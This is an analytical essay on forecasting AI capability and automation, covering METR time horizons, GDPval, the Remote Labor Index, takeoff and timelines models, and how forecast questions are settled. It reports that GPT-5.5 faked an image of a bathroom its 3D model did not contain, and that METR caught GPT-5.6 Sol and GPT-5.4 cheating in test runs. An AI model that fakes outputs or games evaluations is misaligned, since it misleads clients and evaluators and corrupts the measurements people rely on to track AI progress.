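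Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work matters more. Unlike METR's tasks, the O*NET ones draw on many kinds of knowledge and often have no single right answer. This is plausible, but if the slope were steep for software and flat for other work, computer and mathematical jobs should stand out in their table. The slope for those jobs is −0.29, almost the same as for all jobs together.

The format of the test is a more likely cause. A 20-hour programming job doesn't fit into a description of about 150 words and a 700-word reply, so the model writes a short piece about the job instead. It opens no files and runs no code, so it can't fail partway through a long series of steps. The selection of tasks may also have flattened the curve. GPT-5 rejected examples that needed outside information or anything other than text, and long tasks probably need those more often.

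The method of grading may also matter. METR's computers grade code by running it, while a worker reading an answer can miss a mistake or dislike a good reply. If graders accepted a fifth of bad answers and rejected a fifth of good ones, a curve that truly falls from 98% to 2% would appear to fall from 79% to 21%, and its slope in log-odds would shrink to about a third of its true value. Mertens and colleagues doubt that such noise biases their results much, but errors at that rate would explain a large part of the difference.

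### The projection for 2030

To project forward, Mertens and colleagues fitted another curve to the leading models only, with R for a model's release date in years since January 2023:

log-odds of success = 0.44 − 0.31·log₁₀(T) + 0.41·R

The table applies this equation to a very short task, a median-length task and a very long task, which together span nearly the whole range of lengths in the survey.

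| Human time | January 2024 | January 2027 | January 2030 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 65% | 86% | 96% | November 2027 |
| 2.75 hours | 54% | 80% | 93% | December 2028 |
| 120 hours | 42% | 71% | 89% | March 2030 |

The published projection is that by 2030 AI will produce minimally sufficient work in 88% to 97% of attempts, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's.

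If AI gets 90% of answers right but an employer can't tell which tenth are bad, the employer still has to check all of them, so a 90% success rate doesn't mean that AI has automated 90% of tasks. If employers hand over a task only once AI succeeds at it 90% of the time, then by the equation hardly any of these tasks would qualify before November 2027, and nearly all would by March 2030. A slow rise in success rates could therefore lead to a rapid rise in the number of tasks people hand over. In practice the change would be more spread out, since tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

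The projection assumes that progress continues at the same pace and the curve keeps its shape. A different S-shaped curve gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, because spending on computing power can't grow this fast forever and improvements in hardware and algorithms may slow down. That label now looks doubtful, because METR's measurements suggest that progress has sped up, at least in software, since August 2025, the date of the newest model in the Mertens study. But the projection covers only self-contained text tasks that passed the filters, so even 97% would leave out a great deal of work.

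### GDPval's comparison with professionals

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval measures whether an AI's work is as good as a professional's, rather than whether a manager could use it. According to Epoch AI, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task calls for a real piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field ranks the AI's version against a professional's without being told which is which.

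In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional on nearly half of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. By 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

These figures count ties as successes, so parity is above 50%. If an AI and a professional were equally good and experts declared a tie a fifth of the time, the AI would win or tie 60% of comparisons. A score of 84.9% is therefore well beyond parity on these tasks. But the figures only measure the AI's work relative to the professional's, so an AI can beat a professional's poor report with one that no client would accept, or lose with one that a client could use.

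More recent results are harder to read as a share of tasks. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval that uses Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rank models well but don't measure how often a model matches a professional. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a direct comparison. On the latest version, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Muse Wonder Full second with 1857, so Claude Opus 5.5 should win about 51% of comparisons between the two.

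### The Remote Labor Index's paying client

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a harder test made up of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a median human time of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

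| Best system at the time | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at the launch in 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, latest | 21.25% | 51 |

The last figure comes from Scale Labs' current rankings, where GPT-6 Astra is second with 20.83%, one project behind. With so few projects, sampling error alone is about five points in either direction.

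Some of the increase comes from changes to the test setup rather than better models. The original setup limited computing to $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a newer setup with $50 per project ($150 for Claude Fable 5), a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticizes the first agent's work. The newer setup is a fairer test of what AI can do, but the early scores would probably have been higher with it too.

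The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of model. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and AI still uses such software badly.

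Measured progress here also depends on whether projects are weighted equally or by pay. The median project paid $200 but the average was $633, so an agent that completed only the lower-paid half of the projects would earn at most 17% of the total pay.

GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on one measure of professional work and 6% on another. Much of the gap must come from the material, since GDPval's documents and spreadsheets suit a language model far better than animation does. Even GDPval's high scores don't show that AI can do a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that both benchmarks use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, whereas much of a real job is working out what the task is.

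The RLI also bears on the dispute about slopes, because success did not fall with human time among its projects and if anything rose slightly. These are complete projects with real files, so the flat curve in the MIT study can't be due only to that study's short text answers. The most likely explanation is that in a mixed collection, the type of task matters so much more than its length that the effect of length almost disappears. For example, transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional but still too hard for AI, while some coding that takes a person hours takes AI minutes. The evidence is limited, though, because even Claude Fable 5 passed only 38 projects.

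### What firms adopt

All these curves measure what AI can do when someone gives it everything it needs. Firms also have to collect the information, connect the AI to their software, comply with regulations and check the results. Mertens and colleagues warn that the cost of this work could hold back adoption, especially in small firms.

Checking AI output can by itself remove most of the benefit of automation. Suppose AI gives a usable answer to a one-hour task 60% of the time, and a worker spends 12 minutes checking each answer and redoes the task by hand when the answer is bad. The task then takes an average of 12 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 minutes, which saves 40% of the time. If checking takes 30 minutes, the saving falls to 10%. At a 90% success rate, the saving would be 70% with 12 minutes of checking and 40% with 30, so adoption might lag for years and then accelerate.

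Adoption figures count the people who use AI, not the tasks they have handed over to it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years. Even in freelancing, where the RLI gets its projects, AI has not simply replaced human work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand had shifted between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

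### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecasts how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so that handing work over to AI doesn't itself shift the curve. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably switch to AI within about a year if they made it a priority. This threshold is stricter than requiring AI to do a task in a test, but looser than requiring firms to have adopted it.

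The model uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing that gap would take four years. But in the model, growth speeds up along the way, because AI helps improve chips and algorithms and its success attracts more investment. Davidson gave a 25% chance that crossing the gap would take less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years, and an 80% chance of less than ten.

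The tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much automation speeds up research. In the extreme case where research needs every task in fixed proportions, automating 80% of the tasks lets people concentrate on the other 20%, which makes research at most five times as fast. At 95% the limit is 20 times, and at 99% it is 100 times, so the last few percentage points of automation can speed up research more than the first fifty. Davidson's model has the same tendency, but it is less rigid because it lets more of one task partly make up for less of another.

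In the model, AGI is the point where the curve reaches 100%, and its date depends heavily on how much effective compute the user assumes AGI requires. The model also covers the path to that point, including effects on research and the economy that begin long before AI can do everything.

It is hard to tell whether AI has passed the 20% mark. GDPval's scores are far above it and the RLI's best score is just over it, but neither benchmark samples all cognitive tasks, weights them by their value in 2020, or tests whether switching to AI would pay.

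## How forecasts are built on a graded scale

If a time horizon grows steadily, a forecast based on it needs only one line of arithmetic. A horizon that doubles every D months is 2^(m/D) times as long after m months. A forecaster who sets this equal to the target horizon divided by the current one, and solves for m, gets:

Date = start + doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

METR's latest estimate is a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week, for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. A work year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long, so reaching a one-year horizon would take log₂(50), or about 5.6, doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would get there after 20 months, in May 2028. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would take 40 months, until about January 2030.

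| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten work years | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| 100 work years | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months |

Making the target ten times as long adds only 12 months at the faster rate. An error in the starting value matters even less. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 20 hours, every date in the faster column moves back by 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it scales the whole wait. A forecaster commenting on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* thought AGI within a few years would be hard to reach with steady seven-month doublings. With four-month doublings, the forecaster's own model still usually put AGI after 2027, though sometimes close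 to that year.

The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. For recent models, the 80% horizon has been about a tenth to a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at four to eight hours. Starting from there adds 2.3 to 3.3 doublings. If both horizons double at the same pace, AI would reach a one-year horizon at 80% success in the first half of 2029, about a year later than at 50%.

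### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink, which they call superexponential growth. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, so the following two take 3.24 and 2.92 months. Even an infinite number of such doublings fits into a finite time:

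Total time = first doubling time ÷ fraction by which each doubling shrinks = 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months

| Target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One work year | 20 months | 16 months |
| Ten work years | 32 months | 22 months |
| 100 work years | 44 months | 26 months |
| Infinite | Never | 36 months |

The date of the limit depends heavily on the rate of shrinkage. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the one before, instead of 10%, the limit would be 72 months away, in 2032 instead of 2029.

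In METR's method, an AI with an infinite horizon would succeed at least half the time however long the task took a person. The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b), so it grows without limit if b, the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length, shrinks toward zero. Kokotajlo argued in his exchange with Ngo that this could happen if very long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for long ones. The horizon could also double faster because AI speeds up AI research.

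### Telling the curves apart

The two curves will be hard to tell apart for at least a year. By September 2027 the horizon would be about 400 hours if the doubling time stays constant and about 580 if it shrinks. METR's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was far wider than that gap, so measurements would not reveal the difference. A year later the horizons would be about 4,000 and 55,000 hours. That gap would be large enough to detect, but only with a suite of tasks that take a person two years or more.

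Past data don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to METR's horizons and three other measures, then tested how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. On three of the four measures, including METR's, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. Because Epoch AI used a logarithmic scale for horizons, this means their doubling time dropped once and then stayed constant. But several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in METR's trend to October 2024, when growth sped up by 40%.

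A total can also seem to accelerate when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic's share was rising, and at those rates its growth would level off at tenfold a year. Time horizons could accelerate in the same way if a fast-improving training method is replacing a slower-improving one.

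*METR Time Horizons* builds a forecast on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data. Its author expects the time horizon's current tenfold yearly growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer who spends 1% of the budget on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold at little extra cost, but one who already spends half can at most double it without a bigger budget. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If seven-month doublings returned in September 2027, AI would reach a one-year horizon in about January 2029. Even with the slowdown, the author's median forecast for AGI was three years away.

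Evidence about the causes of growth will probably help more than additional points on the plot. It would help to know whether b is falling. Claude Opus 4.5's unusually low 80% horizon implies a b of about 0.4, compared with 0.6 for a typical earlier model, but a few failures on easy tasks can produce the same pattern. It would also help to know whether AI is already speeding up AI research, which METR went to Anthropic to find out.

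### Which point on the scale matters

To forecast an event from METR's time horizons, such as AI taking over AI research, a forecaster has to decide which horizon corresponds to that event, because a one-year horizon on METR's tasks has no particular importance in itself. Better measurement of horizons doesn't solve this mapping problem.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to have a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Yet he gave slightly less than a 30% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are consistent because research also includes work that is hard to check. But someone who put his horizon forecast into the formula with a target of one work year would conclude that the milestone was about to arrive.

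The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, makes its answer to the mapping problem explicit. Its forecasters include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, and they define their main milestones by what a company would choose to do:

- An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
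- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this as AGI.

Like Davidson's takeoff model, the group's computer model simulates how effective compute grows and how automation speeds up that growth. In the first version, the forecaster chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this version predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

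### From a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). One reason was that METR's new suite and newer models showed faster growth, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

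The basic formula gives a rough estimate of how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and reaching three work years would take 12.6 more doublings. That is 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one, a saving of 19 months. Lowering the target to one work year saves another six, leaving 44. Forty-four months from that model's release is October 2029, well after Kokotajlo's new median, because his forecast also allows growth to accelerate.

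Kokotajlo cut the target from three years to one based on a judgment of how good one model seemed, and no measurement could have shown that one year was right and three years wrong. If he had raised the target to ten years instead, the same formula would have given a forecast about seven months later than the one for three years.

### Measuring speedup instead

By August the forecasters had decided that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as the basis for their model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and the acceleration assumed can change the forecast enormously.

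They kept time horizons as one method and added two others. Their favorite uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

Date = start + doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the target would be reached in May 2028.

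Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The starting value matters much more than it does with time horizons, because subtracting 1 magnifies differences between small uplifts. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, and starting from that gives September 2027.

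Both numbers are doubtful. METR thinks its result was too low because some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to speed up the work. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Switching to uplift therefore replaces an uncertain target with an uncertain starting point. This still seems better, because researchers can study how much AI helps people today, but nobody can yet observe an Automated Coder.

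A commenter on the August update objected that AI might accomplish nothing without programmers, however much it speeds them up. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest, the uplift would be 20, but a company that fired its programmers would finish no projects. In the full model, an Automated Coder is possible by assumption, because the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, so AI can eventually do every task.

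The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

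The forecasters then adjusted the results using their own judgment. These are their August dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

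The 10% dates are five months apart, but the 90% dates span 40 years. The forecasters largely agree on how soon an Automated Coder could arrive if everything goes well. They disagree much more about how long it could take if something goes wrong, and the upward trends the model extends contain little information about such delays.

### A simpler model with no time horizons

Thomas Kwa, who led the original work on time horizons, had already built a timelines model that doesn't use them. The model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), has eight parameters, whereas the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa objected that one parameter in the larger model, which controls whether horizon growth accelerates, could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

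Kwa forecasts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, the tasks left to people limit how much automation helps, but Kwa's version is stricter because no task can make up for another:

Speedup of human labor = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

The log-odds of f rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa guessed that getting from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

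That range has a large effect on the forecast. Kwa assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 years at one end of the range and 7.5 years at the other. In the full model, automation speeds up progress, while slower growth in computing power and the increasing difficulty of finding improvements hold it back. The median date for 99% automation is around 2032.

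Kwa chose some cautious assumptions, including that AI never handles 100% of tasks and that growth accelerates only if the inputs do. Kwa still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

This model has a mapping problem too, since someone has to estimate how much real work a given amount of effective compute will automate. Kwa calls this one of the two main uncertainties and describes the parameter values as basically educated guesses. Testing the model against past data probably isn't feasible, because AI automated so little of this work before 2025.

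### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic changed several of these forecasts. METR staff worked at the company from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main result. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

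Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were near 1.3 or 3.

The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit that reading.

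METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

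Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half and compute growth stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labor.

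Cotra's range for this is about four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. The match is suggestive, but both numbers are rough, and a speedup of four times would also have been within her original range.

### The move to 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's results to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the group's most aggressive, their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

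Several methods produced new estimated dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. One extends the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
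| Extend researchers' self-reported speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

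The February date deserves the least weight. When an observation falls in the most extreme 4% of a model's predictions, either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match the observation assumes that something unlikely happened, and those simulations have the most explosive parameters. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss several ways the model may have gone wrong, but reach no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

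The other dates depend less on the model, but most still rely on recent data from a single company. The size of the surprise also depends on which METR estimate is used. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the Anthropic figure of 1.9 implies an AI speedup of about 1.7, while the all-developer figure of 1.4 implies about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a speedup of about 1.3 would hardly have surprised him.

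In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can change the forecast dates greatly.

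## How graded forecasts are settled

The AI Futures Project forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027. The group's definition depends on a company's choice between the AI and human researchers. No company is likely to make that choice in public, so people who disagree about the forecast now may still disagree about it after 2027.

The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* makes nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last of which is simply "AGI 2027". The writer Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that this prediction comes without a definition. Benaich graded the previous year's ten predictions and found that two came true, five partly came true and three failed. The report grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to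 check.

Lee contrasts this with LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of using a human. That definition is much better, though someone would still have to list the tasks and find the experts.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Two well-known questions on the forecasting site Metaculus use a list of four tests in place of a definition of AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is about a system that can pass tests a typical college-educated person would find easy. The other question is about a "general AI system" and uses tests that at least some people can pass.

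| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test (passing as human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the AI |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge (working out what a pronoun refers to) | An average of 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects |
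| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark, on the first try |
| Game or physical task | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot |

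In both questions a single unified system has to pass all four tests, so a developer can't combine four specialized programs.

By early 2026, the Atari game seemed to be the only requirement of the weaker question still unmet. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports Ethan Mollick's count from February, in which GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent of the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT. Those are three different models, so no single system had been shown to pass all three tests, though a newer model probably could.

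Researchers used the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* to test game-playing programs because a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, but companies that sell chatbots have little reason to test them on it. The question can therefore stay open long after AI is able to pass, because nobody has run the trial. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that AI may already be able to pass. Even a successful trial could be disputed, since a model that read walkthroughs of the game during training has arguably had more than 100 hours of help.

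The question in Metaculus (2023) can be settled by a demonstration, by a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The last two options keep the question from staying open forever if no one runs the trial, but a forecaster who thought it was about playing a game might lose because of a developer's statement.

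On the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another objected that the market depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

The model car task is the most likely obstacle to settling the general AI question, since an AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would fail it. Someone also has to organize the Turing test and enter a system built to pass as human, which most companies have no commercial reason to build.

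Anthony's question was still open in October 2025, with a community estimate of October 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows the other still open in March 2026, with an estimate of September 2032. Neither question is known to have resolved since. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither named a test, so their announcements don't meet either question's criteria.

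### Disputes over a single number

A forecasting question based on one measurement can't be held up by a separate requirement, such as playing an old video game. But its author still has to specify which version of the measure counts, who does the measuring, which models are eligible, how to treat confidence intervals, and what happens if the measure is discontinued. METR's record on time horizons shows that each of these can change the answer.

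On January 14, 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then changed its task suite twice that year, introducing Time Horizon 1.1 later in January and TH2 in November. *METR Time Horizons* noted that the first change also made the measured trend faster.

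METR also corrects its results. On March 3, 2026, it fixed a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry explains in a note for METR that the calculation had included a penalty on steep curves. This made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, so progress looked a little faster than it was.

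By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. In April the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". On May 8 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, and none took more than 30 hours. A 100-hour horizon on that suite would have required extrapolating to more than three times the length of the longest task. The new suite has longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still warn in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

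Some leading models have no score, and others get one late. After the May 8 update, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR didn't add it until February 3. METR publishes a horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. That policy is sensible for an evaluator, but the strongest models are the hardest to measure, so they may be the most likely to have no score.

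The largest dispute over a score concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating in a larger share of its runs than for any other public model tested with the same software. The horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
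| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. It also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the instructions might change a score even if the model stayed the same.

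Counting the disallowed runs had also raised the estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, but by much less. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 had a horizon of about 5.7 hours by the standard method and about 13 hours if those runs counted, a factor of 2.3. The factor for GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 24.

### A question about a 100-hour horizon

Suppose a forecaster asks, "Will AI have a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours by June 30, 2027?" It is reasonable to be unsure. Faisal reported a time horizon of one work week for GPT-6 Astra, which is 1.3 doublings short of 100 hours. AI would reach 100 hours in about February 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in about June if it doubles every seven.

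The forecast's wording doesn't specify whose measurement counts. If METR reported 75 hours for a model, ErnestScribbler's adjustment for people's failed attempts would raise that to between 96 and 110 hours, and both sides could claim to have won.

A better version would be: "On December 31, 2027, will METR's website show a 50% time horizon of at least 100 hours on the TH2 suite for a model that was publicly available by June 30, 2027?" It needs five rules:

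1. Only METR's own point estimates count. Confidence intervals and other people's reanalyses don't. A suite with a new name or version number is a different suite.
2. Runs that METR judges to be cheating count as failures, even if METR also publishes other estimates.
3. The figures on the website on December 31 are final. They include any corrections METR has made by then, and later corrections change nothing.
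4. An estimate that METR calls unreliable can't produce a "yes", and neither can a model without a published TH2 horizon.
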